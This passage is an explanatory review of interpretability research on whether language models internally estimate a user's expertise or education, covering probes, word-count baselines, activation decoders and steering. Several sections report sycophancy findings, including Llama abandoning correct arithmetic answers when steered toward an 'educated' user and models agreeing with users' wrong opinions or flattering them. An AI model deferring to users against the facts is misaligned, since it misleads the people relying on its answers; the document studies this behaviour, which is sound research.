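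With reasoning switched off, the drop shrank to 1.70 points, or 45% of its original size. The stated job therefore seems to have affected the answers partly through the model's written reasoning and partly in some other way. But a job testing AI models also suggests that the conversation is a test, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of what the user knows. It does show that information about a user's work can affect an answer even when the model writes no reasoning. A chatbot that never mentions that the database administrator is an expert may still have estimated her expertise and used that estimate in its reply.

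## Reading the user's expertise from the model's internal activity

A model might estimate a user's expertise without ever mentioning it, so researchers have also looked for the estimate in the model's activations. They record the activations while the model reads a conversation, then train a second program to predict something about the user from them. The predictions are often very accurate, but it is much harder to tell whether that accuracy comes from something the model inferred about the user or only from the words in the conversation.

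### How a linear probe works

The usual tool is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions about databases and knows which of the askers are experts. She runs each question through the model and records the activations at one layer for a single token, often the last one. This gives her a list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ, for each question. The probe has one weight for each position in the list. It multiplies every activation by its weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability:

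p(expert) = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ)

The θs are the weights, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). This function turns a sum of zero into 0.5, a large positive sum into nearly 1 and a large negative sum into nearly 0.

In a simplified example, a model has only two activations and the probe's weights are 1.2 and 0.4. If the database administrator's question produces activations of 1.5 and −0.5, the weighted sum is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, which the probe converts to a 0.83 probability that she is an expert. If the shop owner's question produces −1.0 and 0.5, the sum is −1.0 and the probability that he is an expert is 0.27.

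The researcher labels the expertise of each question's asker, then trains the probe by adjusting its weights until it predicts those labels well. The language model itself doesn't change. She then tests the probe on questions it hasn't seen, because accuracy on the training questions means very little. A probe on Llama 2 13B has 5,120 weights, and with fewer training examples than that, it can usually fit any labels, even random ones.

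A linear probe predicts the user's expertise from a weighted sum of the model's activations. This makes it less likely than a more powerful classifier to infer expertise that the model itself hasn't inferred, but it still can. Suppose one activation tracks column names, another tracks formal verbs and a third tracks complaints about waiting. The probe can combine them into a good prediction of expertise even if the model never does. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information, which researchers test separately by steering.

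### Education in role-played conversations

Chen and colleagues found no suitable real conversations from users whose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status were known, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write both sides of the conversations. For gender, for example, they told the model whether the user was male or female and asked for a conversation that reflected it. The education set has 4,500 conversations on 158 topics, with users at three levels: some schooling, high school, and college or beyond.

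The researchers trained one probe for each education level to distinguish it from the other two. They used 80% of the conversations for training and the remaining 900 for testing. The probes identified the user's education level with 0.96 accuracy, compared with about 0.33 for guessing.

To get this figure, Chen and colleagues added the sentence "I think the [attribute] of this user is" after the user's last message, with the name of the trait filled in, and took the activations from its final token. This prompts the model to guess, so the result has the same weakness as asking the model directly. They also trained probes on the last token of the user's own message, where nothing had prompted a guess. Those probes reached 0.93, which is more relevant to ordinary conversations. Both figures come from whichever layer did best on the 900 test conversations, so they are probably slightly too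 high.

The probe successfully identified users' education from the same conversations in which GPT-4 couldn't reliably identify it. On the other three traits, GPT-4 agreed with the intended label for 88% to 95% of conversations. One likely reason for the probe's success is that it learned from 3,600 labelled examples. It could pick up how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays someone with little schooling, whether or not real people with little schooling write that way.

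Chen and colleagues argue that the probes don't simply pick up information from the raw text, because accuracy generally rose from the early layers to the later ones. But the probes read the activations of the same token, "is", in every conversation. Before the first layer, those activations are identical for every user, so a probe could only guess. Each layer then adds information from earlier tokens, so accuracy would rise at first even if the layers only collected words from the conversation.

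The team also tested the probes on nineteen people, who chatted with a version of the model that displayed its apparent estimates of them, partly to see how accurate those estimates were. The test gives little evidence of accuracy on education, because all nineteen had at least a college degree, nine of them doctorates, so a display that always showed "college and beyond" would have been right for everyone.

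Viegas (2024), who co-wrote the paper, later asked in a lecture whether a probe that labels a Rolls-Royce owner wealthy detects an attribute of the user or of the user's words.

### A probe for Python skill

Probes for expertise itself are rare. One small, informal project trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to tell expert from novice Python programmers. ChatGPT wrote 400 prompts based on 50 programming problems, such as a loop that misses an element. Each problem had equal numbers of expert and novice prompts, so the topic alone couldn't predict the user's level. The instructions to ChatGPT also ruled out any mention of the user's experience.

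The probe at layer 16 classified 88.3% of the test prompts correctly. The test set was a fifth of the data, or about 80 prompts, so chance could move that figure by about seven points either way. In a comparison on 20 prompts, the probe classified all of them correctly, and the model classified 16 correctly when asked.

However, probes on the very first layers were also highly accurate, and those layers have had little chance to combine the words of a prompt into a judgement of its writer. The weights of the earliest probe most closely resembled the model's vector for the word "strategy", which suggests that the prompts ChatGPT wrote as experts and as novices differed in their use of a few words. The person who ran the project also suspected that the probes were picking up patterns in the generated prompts, possibly including their length.

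Later layers were not much easier to interpret. The project compared the probes with a published dictionary of directions in Gemma's activations, each with a short description of the text that activates it. At layer 20, the closest match was a direction for technical programming terms on the novice side and one for chemical processes on the expert side. We would expect programming terms to point to experts, if anything, and chemical processes to have nothing to do with Python. The matches were weak, though, so they may mean very little.

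The probe also classified a prompt made up only of punctuation as an expert's, with complete confidence. A probe of this kind must assign every input to one of its categories, so it has no output for a prompt that contains no evidence about the user's expertise. It did badly in conversations with several messages, switching from novice to expert with full confidence after a single message. In a separate conversation, the model rated the user a novice after each of four increasingly expert messages. Either the model's view of the user was very slow to change, or the probe was reading the latest message rather than any view of the user.

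The project didn't check how well a classifier could infer the user's expertise from the text alone. That comparison would have shown whether the probe needed the language model.

### Counting words instead

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran this check on the conversations from Chen and colleagues. His text-only baseline uses no language model. It counts single words, pairs of adjacent words, and strings of two to four characters. For the administrator's question, the counts would include "lookups", "orders table" and "r_id". The baseline gives more weight to items that are rare in other conversations, and a linear classifier then predicts the user's trait from the weighted counts.

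The table compares the accuracy of this baseline with the accuracies that Chen and colleagues published.

| Trait | Always choosing the most common category | Text-only baseline | Probe after the added sentence | Probe on the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

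For education, a baseline that counts words and characters was slightly more accurate than probes that read the model's activations. The difference between the baseline and the better probe is too small to matter, since the baseline's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 0.98 and Garg divided the conversations into training and test sets himself, but the probes still showed no advantage. When the probe was applied to the user's own message, without an added sentence prompting the model to guess the trait, it was less accurate than the baseline for all four traits.

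Garg proposes a score for comparisons like this one. It measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result a probe covers:

score = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the best accuracy possible with the full input. Garg can't estimate it for these conversations, so he sets it to 1. He calls the gap in the denominator the headroom. For gender, the rounded figures give (0.94 − 0.92)/(1 − 0.92) = 0.25, so the probe covers a quarter of the headroom. Garg's published score is 0.27, presumably because he used unrounded figures.

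The same calculation for education gives (0.96 − 0.97)/(1 − 0.97), or −0.33, while the published score is −0.24. The difference comes from rounding, which has a large effect because the denominator is only about 0.03. Changing the probe's accuracy by one percentage point, or nine of the 900 conversations, would change the score by about 0.33. Garg warns that the score is unstable when the baseline is this close to 1, and he relies on the plain accuracies instead.

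The baseline did about as well when it had only the user's side of the conversation (0.98 for education), so the giveaway wording is in what the role-played users write, not in the chatbot's answers. Some of that wording seems specific to the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the baseline on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama 2 Chat, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. Baselines trained and tested on Llama's conversations reached 0.93 and 0.97. Accuracy for gender fell to 0.76, but probably not because of the change of model, since even a baseline trained on Llama's conversations reached only 0.77. Garg couldn't run this test for education because the released data contain no education conversations written by Llama.

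A probe can beat a text-only baseline even though the activations contain no more information than the text. The baseline learns only from its few thousand training conversations. If none of them mentions a "covering index", the baseline can't use the term to judge a new user's expertise. The language model encountered the term in pretraining and may have learned who uses it, which could help a probe. Headroom is the range within which such knowledge, or any real inference by the model, could raise a probe's accuracy.

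The education result has almost no headroom, so it can't show whether Llama 2 Chat estimates how much schooling the user has had or only keeps a record of the words. A probe could be about 96% accurate on these conversations in either case, so the accuracy isn't evidence for or against the claim that the model has such an estimate. Garg draws the same conclusion, and notes that the conversations were meant to reveal the trait.

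His reanalysis of other probes shows what a more convincing result would look like. In earlier work on truth, researchers trained probes on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller. A text-only baseline scores 0.97 to 0.99 on these statements, so high accuracy there proves little. But the same probes reached 0.97 on statements that translate Spanish words into English, while a baseline trained on the number statements got 0.49, no better than guessing. The probes therefore covered 94% of the headroom between the baseline and perfect accuracy. Wording cues learned from the number statements didn't help with the translations, so the language model must have contributed something.

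For expertise, a probe trained on database questions could be tested on questions from tax lawyers, and the same comparison with a word-count baseline would strengthen that test. If the probe identified the lawyers as experts and the baseline didn't, database vocabulary couldn't explain the probe's success. General habits of expert writing, such as leaving out greetings, might still carry over between the fields, but the baseline would pick up many of those too.

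### The model's own judgement as the label

Chen and colleagues labelled each conversation with the trait they had asked for. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* instead takes its labels from the model's own answers to questions about the user. For each conversation and each of 13 traits, the researchers gave the model several versions of a multiple-choice question, rotated the order of the options, and averaged the probabilities the model gave to each option. They then trained probes to predict the most probable answer from activations at the end of the conversation, before any of these questions appeared.

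If the model takes the database administrator for a beginner, the correct label for the probe is "beginner". Using the model's estimate as the label suits the dispute between the two accounts, because the inference account is about what the model estimates, whether or not the estimate is true. A probe's accuracy therefore does not measure how well the model judges people.

The conversations came from two collections, one of about 27,000 real exchanges with chatbots and one of about 31,000 prompts designed to get a model to misbehave. The paper describes the combined set as natural conversations, though more than half of it isn't ordinary chat.

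For comparison, the researchers trained other probes on prompts that stated a trait, such as "I don't have much money", before an everyday task, such as explaining why people must file tax returns. Then they tested each kind of probe on both kinds of text. They scored the probes by macro-F1. For each category, this measure combines how often the probe is right when it names that category with how many of the category's members it finds. It then averages the results, giving rare categories the same weight as common ones. Guessing would score about 0.34.

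| Model | Training text for the probe | Macro-F1 on stated traits | Macro-F1 on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stated traits | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural conversations | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | Stated traits | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 8B | Natural conversations | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Stated traits | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Natural conversations | 0.65 | 0.70 |

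The scores of 0.98 and 0.99 are less impressive than they look. The researchers stated each value of a trait in only four ways. They held back 30 of the 100 everyday tasks for testing, but apparently used the same four sentences in training and testing. A probe could score very well by recognizing those sentences, and a word count presumably could too.

The fall to 0.43 shows that whatever these probes recognized in Llama mostly doesn't determine its judgements in natural conversations. However, the two tests differ in both their text and their definition of a right answer, which is the stated trait in the first test and the model's judgement in the second. A probe that correctly read a user's income would lose points in the second test wherever the model's judgement of it was wrong.

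Even so, a probe trained on sentences like "I've run databases for ten years" probably wouldn't identify an administrator who only mentions "customer_id". The same doubt applies to many experiments in which the prompt explicitly describes the user.

Probes trained on the model's own judgements did better across the two kinds of text, which suggests that they picked up more than a few set phrases. It's unclear how much more, because the researchers compared them with random numbers and not with a text-only baseline. The model bases its judgements of the user on the text, so word counts might predict those judgements fairly well. Garg's objection therefore hasn't been answered for these probes. The judgements are also the model's answers when asked about the user, so predicting them from earlier activations doesn't show that the model had already made them.

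The answers also depended somewhat on how the researchers asked. On average, between 72% and 78% of the versions of a question produced the model's most common answer, so no probe could be expected to predict the answers perfectly.

The 13 traits don't include expertise. The closest is the complexity of the user's reasoning, which can be simple, moderate or sophisticated. Education has only two values, school and university, and Llama assigned "university" to 94% of conversations. A probe that always predicted "university" would be 94% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.48. The scores in the table are averages over all 13 traits, so they don't show how well the probes predicted reasoning complexity or education.

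The researchers also compressed each user's activations to 128 numbers, which kept nearly all the information that the probes could read. These summaries were very similar across users, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. The average summary corresponded to a middle-income European man with no bad intentions, although only the reading of intentions was confident. If models store an estimate of expertise in the same way, much of it may be a default that the user's words shift only slightly.

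### Decoders that answer in words

A probe can detect only the trait it was trained to detect. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2025) instead trained a decoder that takes a model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language, such as what nationality the model attributes to the user.

A model's "revealed belief" about a user is the opinion researchers infer from what the model does, rather than by asking it. If a user asks where to renew a driver's license and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it is treating the user as someone who lives in Japan. Another language model reads the reply and picks the trait that the first model assumed. To look for a revealed belief about the shop owner's expertise, a researcher could have the model recommend him a book on databases and check whether it is a beginner's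 guide. But the recommendation is still only a reply, so on the correlation account his plain wording could lead to the beginner's guide directly, without the model inferring his expertise.

The decoder began as a copy of the model under study, Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Choi and colleagues trained it on tens of thousands of examples in which a system prompt indicated something about the user and the reply clearly took it into account. In one example, the system prompt says that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The decoder received only the activations for the user's question, which doesn't mention exercise, so it could detect the user's habits only if the model had carried that information forward from the system prompt. This is good evidence that models carry what they have read about a user into their processing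 of a later question, but the system prompt supplied the trait, so the model didn't have to infer it.

The harder test used real conversations from people who had filled in a survey about themselves. On gender, the decoder for the smaller model matched the survey 61% of the time, compared with 56% for simply asking the model. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the survey answers did. This suggests that true labels are the wrong target for learning what the model assumes. For the larger model, the decoder matched the survey 47% of the time, compared with 26% or 6% for asking directly, depending on the form of the question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable.

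Revealed beliefs were hard to collect. When Choi and colleagues had the smaller model write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. For gender, only requests for a Wikipedia-style summary of the user's life or for an obituary worked well. For the other traits in the survey, and for the larger model, they found no requests that weren't heavily biased. Revealed beliefs about expertise would probably be easier to collect, since many ordinary requests require the model to judge what the user knows. Choi and colleagues list technical proficiency as an example of a trait that a model might represent, but they report no results for it.

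Linear probes did worse than the decoder on unfamiliar kinds of text, but the comparison was uneven. The probes had access to five tokens that mark the start of the chatbot's reply, while the decoder could use the user's whole message.

That access also makes the decoder's success harder to interpret. The decoder is itself a language model, so it could recover what the user wrote from the activations and then guess the user's gender from that text. Its agreement with revealed beliefs doesn't rule this out, because the decoder started as a copy of the model under study and might make the same mistakes. The fairest baseline would be another copy with the same training that receives the conversation as text. Choi and colleagues instead asked the original model, which had no such training, and compared its answers with the decoder's.

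*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a decoder, called an activation verbalizer, that doesn't need questions or labels. It turns the activations for one token into a short description, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from that description alone. Both begin as copies of the model under study, and training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

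If a description of the shop owner's message called him a beginner, that would be stronger evidence than a probe's classification, because no one had offered "beginner" as an option. The descriptions do pick up user traits that can be inferred from context, including gender and occupation. Occupation is related to expertise, though knowing that someone runs a shop doesn't establish what he knows about databases. A description that left out the user's expertise wouldn't show that the model had no estimate of it, since the reconstruction misses a good part of the activations.

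The most detailed example about a user comes from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In five such conversations, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply well before the model began to write in it. In the Russian case, they suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the message to "champagne".

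The descriptions look like a mistaken inference about a user, but they led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English and left the replies in the original language. A model trained on these pairs would learn to answer certain English prompts in Russian. It could do so by inferring that the writer is Russian, or by detecting traces of translation in the text without inferring anything about the writer. The verbalizer's description fits the first explanation better, but its wording isn't reliable enough to decide between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions usually get the theme of a text right but sometimes invent details, for example by naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. "The user is a native Russian speaker" could likewise be a detail invented around the theme of Russian.

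## Changing the internal activity and watching the reply

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about a user, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model writes and check whether the reply changes. This is close to the experiment Jin and colleagues wanted to run, in which the prompt stays the same and only the inferred background changes.

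### How steering works

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations at one or more layers:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

The direction usually comes from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average activations for two kinds of user. The strength α sets how much the activations are changed along that direction.

In the simplified model with two activations, the probe's weights were 1.2 and 0.4. The shop owner's question produced activations of −1.0 and 0.5, so the probe gave a 0.27 probability that he was an expert. Adding 1.5 times the weights changes the activations to 0.8 and 1.1 and raises the probability to 0.80. The owner's message is the same, so if the reply now leaves out the definitions and the advice to make a backup, the change in activations caused the omissions.

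Any large enough push might disturb the model, though, so researchers also try a random push of the same size. Adding −0.6 and 1.8 moves the two activations just as far as the probe's push did, but the probe still gives 0.27 because this push is at right angles to its weights. With 5,120 activations, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the probe's weights. If the reply changes after the probe's push but not after random ones, the size of the push can't explain the change.

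The random-direction control is useful but not very demanding. The model probably makes little use of most random directions, so pushing along any direction it does use might have a larger effect. For a direction labelled "educated user", a push towards "formal text" would be a much harder comparison, but none of the experiments below reports one.

### Following a cue through the model

Steering shows what an internal state can do when a researcher changes it directly, but the inference account is about what the state does in ordinary conversations, when only the user's words affect it. Mediation analysis tests this in two steps. The researcher changes a cue in the prompt and measures the internal state, then keeps the cue fixed, changes the state and measures the reply. If the cue changes the state and the state changes the reply, the cue can affect the reply through the state.

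She still doesn't know how much of the cue's effect depends on the internal state. In the earlier example, 64% of the people who used the term "B-tree" got a reply without definitions, compared with 25% of those who didn't, a difference of 39 percentage points. Suppose she keeps "B-tree" in the prompt but sets the state to the value it would have had without the term. If the share of replies without definitions falls from 64% to 30%, then 34 of the 39 points depended on the state. If it stays near 64%, the term affects the reply almost entirely in some other way, even if a large change to the state can also change replies.

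For this test, the change to the state must be about as large as the one the cue produces. One way to ensure that is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies some activations from one run into the other, so the model receives values that it produced itself. But the copied activations may also carry other differences between the prompts, such as register.

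### Steering towards more or less education

Chen and colleagues used their probes' weights to steer Llama 2 Chat 13B towards different levels of education on 30 questions, and GPT-4 judged whether the replies matched the intended levels. Steering succeeded on all 30 questions with the control probes, which they had trained on the user's own message, and on 26 (0.87) with the reading probes, which they had trained on an added sentence about the user.

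The reading probes were slightly better at identifying education but worse at changing the replies. The gap of four questions could easily be chance. Still, the best direction for predicting a trait need not be the best one for steering, because a probe can use anything that correlates with education, including signals that have no effect on the reply.

A change of register alone would almost certainly pass this test. If the direction stood for "scholarly text", pushing along it would produce longer words and more caveats, and GPT-4 would match such a reply to a college graduate. The score of 1.00 therefore shows that the push changes replies in ways associated with education, but not that the model was adapting to a person.

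A better test would measure something that register doesn't determine, such as whether the reply to the shop owner includes the advice about a backup. Prices offer a similar test for socioeconomic status. In *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), gradually raising a model's estimate of the user's status gradually raised the prices of the items it suggested. A price is more than a matter of phrasing, although expensive products do come with their own vocabulary.

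That study extended the work to several open models, using the same four traits, including education. To test whether cues in the prompt change a model's internal state, the researchers removed single words from the user's message and measured how the probe's prediction changed. To test whether that state affects the reply, they edited the activations while the models answered 120 requests. They report that these edits had the same effects as stating the user's traits in the prompt, and that the internal representation of the user affected the replies in every model they tested.

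The comparison with stated traits makes it less likely that the edits merely disrupted the models. But stating that someone has a college degree can also make scholarly wording more likely through ordinary associations between words, and edits that reproduce the statement's effect could work the same way. The study also measured how words change the internal state separately from how the state changes the reply. A word may change the state only slightly, while the researchers' edits change it a great deal, so the results don't show how much of a word's normal effect on the reply passes through the state.

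*What gives you away*, an informal study from August 2026, examined the first link in more detail. It changed one feature at a time in 48 neutral messages, producing 520 pairs. In Llama 3.2 3B, more complex grammar tended to raise the probe's estimate of education, while adding typos lowered the estimated category in about 8% of cases. Three other models showed much the same pattern. If models estimate expertise from the same features, they could underestimate the expertise of the administrator who writes about databases in a second language.

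Expanding contractions, such as changing "I'm" to "I am", makes a sentence more formal but had almost no effect on the education probe's estimate. This is slight evidence that the probe detects more than register. However, contractions are only one sign of formality, and the effect of complex grammar fits the register explanation well.

The same study includes one example, about gender rather than expertise, in which the experimenter reversed the change in the model's internal state but left the cue in the prompt. The user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight, and the probe gave a 0.88 probability that the user was male. Adding an emoji to the prompt made the probe give a 0.90 probability that the user was female, and the reply put more emphasis on anxiety and reassurance. The experimenter then steered the activations back towards "male" without removing the emoji.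 The probability of male rose to 0.998, and the extra emphasis on anxiety disappeared.

Mediation predicts this pattern, but this is a single example without a random push for comparison, and the push went past the original 0.88. It is also unclear what the direction represents. The probe was more confident that the user was male after the phrase "My husband and I" than after a neutral message, so it seems to respond partly to masculine words, whoever wrote them.

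### A thousand arithmetic problems

Another informal experiment from August 2026, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, reports a steering result on education. It gave Llama 2 Chat 13B a conversation in which the model had already answered a grade-school maths problem correctly. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and their owner uses seven and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. The user then insists, without giving a reason, that the answer is $22.

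The experimenter ran 1,000 such problems under four conditions: no steering, a push towards "college-educated or more", an equal push in the opposite direction, and a random push of the same size. In a follow-up, the model's first answer was wrong and the user's correction was right. The table shows how often Llama accepted the user's answer.

| Push on the activations | User wrong | User right |
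|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 86% |
| Towards "educated" | 97% | 99.5% |
| Away from "educated" | 39% | 64% |
| Random direction | No change | 85% |

A reply can defend 18 in long words as easily as in short ones, so a direction that affected only vocabulary and sentence length shouldn't produce the change from 18 to 22 in this table. The prompt was identical in every condition, so copying from the user's wording can't explain the difference either. The inference account predicts that changing the model's estimate of the user will also change features of the reply that have no obvious connection to the cues from which a model might infer education, and conceding a sum is one such feature.

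The state changed by the push reflects how a message is written, changes how much weight the message gets and affects the answer to a maths problem. In this way it already does part of what an estimate of the user would do. A defender of the correlation account can still say that the push changed a record of the prompt's wording. Perhaps people in the training text concede more readily to well-written objections, and the model learned that link without learning anything about the writers.

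The experimenter and two commenters disagreed about whether Llama was behaving sensibly. One commenter argued that a coding assistant should give way more readily to a good programmer than to someone who doesn't understand the subject. The experimenter replied that this user had given no argument, and that Llama's replies were shortest in the condition where it conceded most, so it evidently wasn't writing out a new check of the answer. The other commenter thought such problems might be hard enough for an old, weak model that deferring was reasonable. Llama also may not have worked out the first answer itself, since the experimenter supplied that part of the conversation.

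### Trust in the user, or readiness to give way

The direction labelled "educated" may carry deference, a readiness to accept whatever the user says, which would be a simpler explanation for the table. Steering along it made Llama concede more often whether the user was right or wrong. Without steering, Llama accepted correct answers 24 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With steering towards "educated", the gap was only 2.5 points, although acceptance rates were so close to 100% that there was little room for a larger gap.

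A real estimate of the user's competence could also have this effect. People who come to trust a colleague more will accept more of her corrections, including some bad ones. Attributing the correction to somebody else could separate the two explanations. If the user writes "my brother says it's 22", the user's own education should matter less, but a general tendency to give in should matter as much as before.

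Experiments that state the user's expertise in the prompt give mixed evidence that expertise affects deference. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed that rate by at most 4.4% in any model. By contrast, the two education pushes on Llama's internal activity produced rates 58 points apart. If both methods changed the same estimate of the user, it is hard to explain why their effects differ so much, though models might discount what users say about themselves.

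*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) offers another explanation. The earlier work described users' competence, such as being able to work independently on common tasks, without indicating social standing. The newer work used roles from first-year medical student to board-certified physician, and it attributes the increase in deference to the hierarchy among them. A college education also signals both knowledge and status. A direction for "educated" might therefore affect agreement because of the status, even if the model doesn't judge whether this user can do arithmetic.

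In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), models generally gave way more often when the user's objection was assertive than when it was neutral, and most often when it came from an expert in the field. The details varied by model, and the step from neutral to assertive changes the user's tone but not his knowledge. A model's reply can also depend on what the user seems to want. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) report evidence that models' assumptions about users causally affect how much the models flatter them. The most common assumption in their data was that the user was "seeking validation". Pushing a model's internal activity towards "educated" could also change an assumption like this.

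Deference also may not be a single thing inside a model. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compared a user's claim of expertise with the verified authority of an outside source, keeping the recommended answer the same, and concluded that the two aren't interchangeable. It also describes earlier work on professional authority in which the change in activations for a particular question could reproduce many of the model's changed answers, but a direction averaged over many questions had very little effect. The education direction did work across 1,000 arithmetic problems, but those problems all had the same form, so the result doesn't show whether the same direction would make Llama concede a point about databases or tax law.

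### A choice that steering didn't change

The informal project on Python skill comes closest to a steering experiment on expertise itself. Steering Gemma's activations changed the style of its replies but not the main decision. These results look almost like the reverse of the arithmetic experiment's.

The user was writing a program to multiply matrices and asked for help with one of two optimisations, either a simple method called tiling or a harder method that makes better use of memory. Which one Gemma discussed depended on whether an opening message had presented the user as a novice or an expert. The experimenter then kept the novice opening and pushed the activations towards "expert", hoping Gemma would switch to the harder method.

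Steering at strengths from 10 to 310 never stopped the model from treating the user as a beginner. Even at 310, it recommended tiling as more approachable for beginners. Steering did make the replies shorter, and one mentioned Strassen's algorithm, a faster and more advanced way to multiply matrices. Steering in the opposite direction, after an expert opening, made the explanations longer.

If the direction represented the model's estimate of the user's expertise, and that estimate determined which method to teach, a strong enough push should have changed the choice. It didn't, so the probe had probably found something closer to the style of an expert's message. The opening message evidently affected the choice of method, but through internal activity that this push didn't change.

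The test had weaknesses that could also explain the failure. The experimenter trained the probe on the base version of Gemma but used it to steer the chat version. The push changed only the last token's activations at layer 16, so later layers could still draw on the novice message through the earlier tokens. The novice opening also apparently included an instruction to treat the user as a beginner for the rest of the conversation. Gemma could have followed it even if the push had changed its estimate of what the user knew.

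The project also didn't test a push in a random direction for comparison. Disturbing a model at high strengths could plausibly shorten its replies, so even the changes in style are weak evidence that the direction was related to expertise. The project is mainly useful as a warning that shorter or more technical replies don't prove that steering has changed what a model assumes about the user.

### Removing the signal of a cue

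Researchers can remove a direction from the activations instead of adding one. Harding proposed this as a test of whether a model uses information.

Yan and colleagues tried this with film recommendations. GPT-4o wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one neutral and one with implicit cues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or playground games. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. The researchers used activation patching to find the layers through which the cues affected the answer, then subtracted the activations for the neutral conversation from those for the conversation with cues.

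Across five models, the size of this difference in internal states correlated with the change in the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. The correlations were weak where the recommendations hardly changed, as with cues that the user was White. But they don't show whether the states describe the user or the topic, because in either case we would expect answers to differ more when the states do.

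Another of their results suggests that the cues did not simply feed one shared estimate of the user's group. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, the researchers could partly reconstruct its signal from the signals for each kind alone, with an average fit of 0.58 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect. With signals from a different conversation that had cues to the same groups, the fit fell to between 0.04 and 0.16. Most of the signal was therefore specific to the conversation, which is easier to explain if the signal reflects what the user talked about.

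To remove what the conversations did have in common, the researchers averaged the differences over many of them and took out the resulting direction *v*:

new activations = old activations − α × (the part of the old activations along *v*)

With α = 1, this removes the signal exactly. The researchers went up to α = 5, which turns a component of 2 into −8 and so gives the model a strong signal in the opposite direction.

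At that strength, removing the race direction from Qwen3 8B reduced the share of films associated with the cued race by 12.8 percentage points when the conversation also had cues to age, or about two fewer such films in every three lists of five. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by at most 2.8 points, so the models still worked.

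Removal worked up to 9.2 times as well on Qwen as a prompt telling the model to ignore the user's demographics, by the researchers' measure of how far the recommendations had moved. In Mistral 7B, the same instruction sometimes moved the recommendations in the wrong direction. A cue can evidently still influence a model that has been told to ignore it.

Removing the influence of one trait without affecting another was less reliable. The researchers tried this in 18 settings across three models, each with cues to two traits. The targeted content fell significantly in seven settings, and the other trait's content stayed the same in only three of those. In the best case, removing Mistral's gender direction lowered gender-associated films by 16.9 points and changed race-associated films by 0.4 points. In Qwen, removing the race direction lowered race-associated films by 13.0 points but also lowered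 age-associated films by 10.4.

This is good causal evidence that an internal signal connects the cues to the recommendations. Yan and colleagues say they are not claiming that the model infers who the user is, and they acknowledge that they can't separate a representation of the user from the topic of the cues. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa might get more films with Black characters because the model infers that she is Black, or because films about Black culture fit the conversation. An experiment on expertise would have the same problem with "B-tree", because the term is evidence about the administrator and also makes certain advice relevant.

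### Changing the model's answers about the user

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* looks for a direction suited to both reading and steering. It uses two frozen copies of the same model. The first receives a conversation, and a trained map compresses that copy's activations to 128 numbers. A second map writes those numbers into the other copy, which hasn't received the conversation and must answer multiple-choice questions about the user. Training adjusts the two maps until the second copy gives the same answers as the first.

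To change a trait, the researchers averaged the 128 numbers for users with one value of the trait and subtracted the result from the average for users with another value. They then shifted the model's internal activity in that direction. They tested 86 such changes on 50 conversations each, or 4,300 trials per model, and counted how often the model's answer about the trait switched. They tried several strengths for each method and reported the best result.

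| Model | Push through the trained map | Push on the original activations | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The random pushes switched more than a quarter of Qwen's answers. Without that comparison, the 38% success rate on the original activations might look more impressive than it is. The pushes could also be very large, with tested strengths on Llama reaching 1.9 times the average length of the activations.

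The advantage over random pushes is clear in all three models, but the test measured something close to what the maps were trained to do. The researchers trained the second map to write information into the model that would change its answers to multiple-choice questions about users, and the test counted changes in those answers. The result shows that a compact internal state can control what a model says about a user when asked, but not whether the same state shapes a reply about slow databases.

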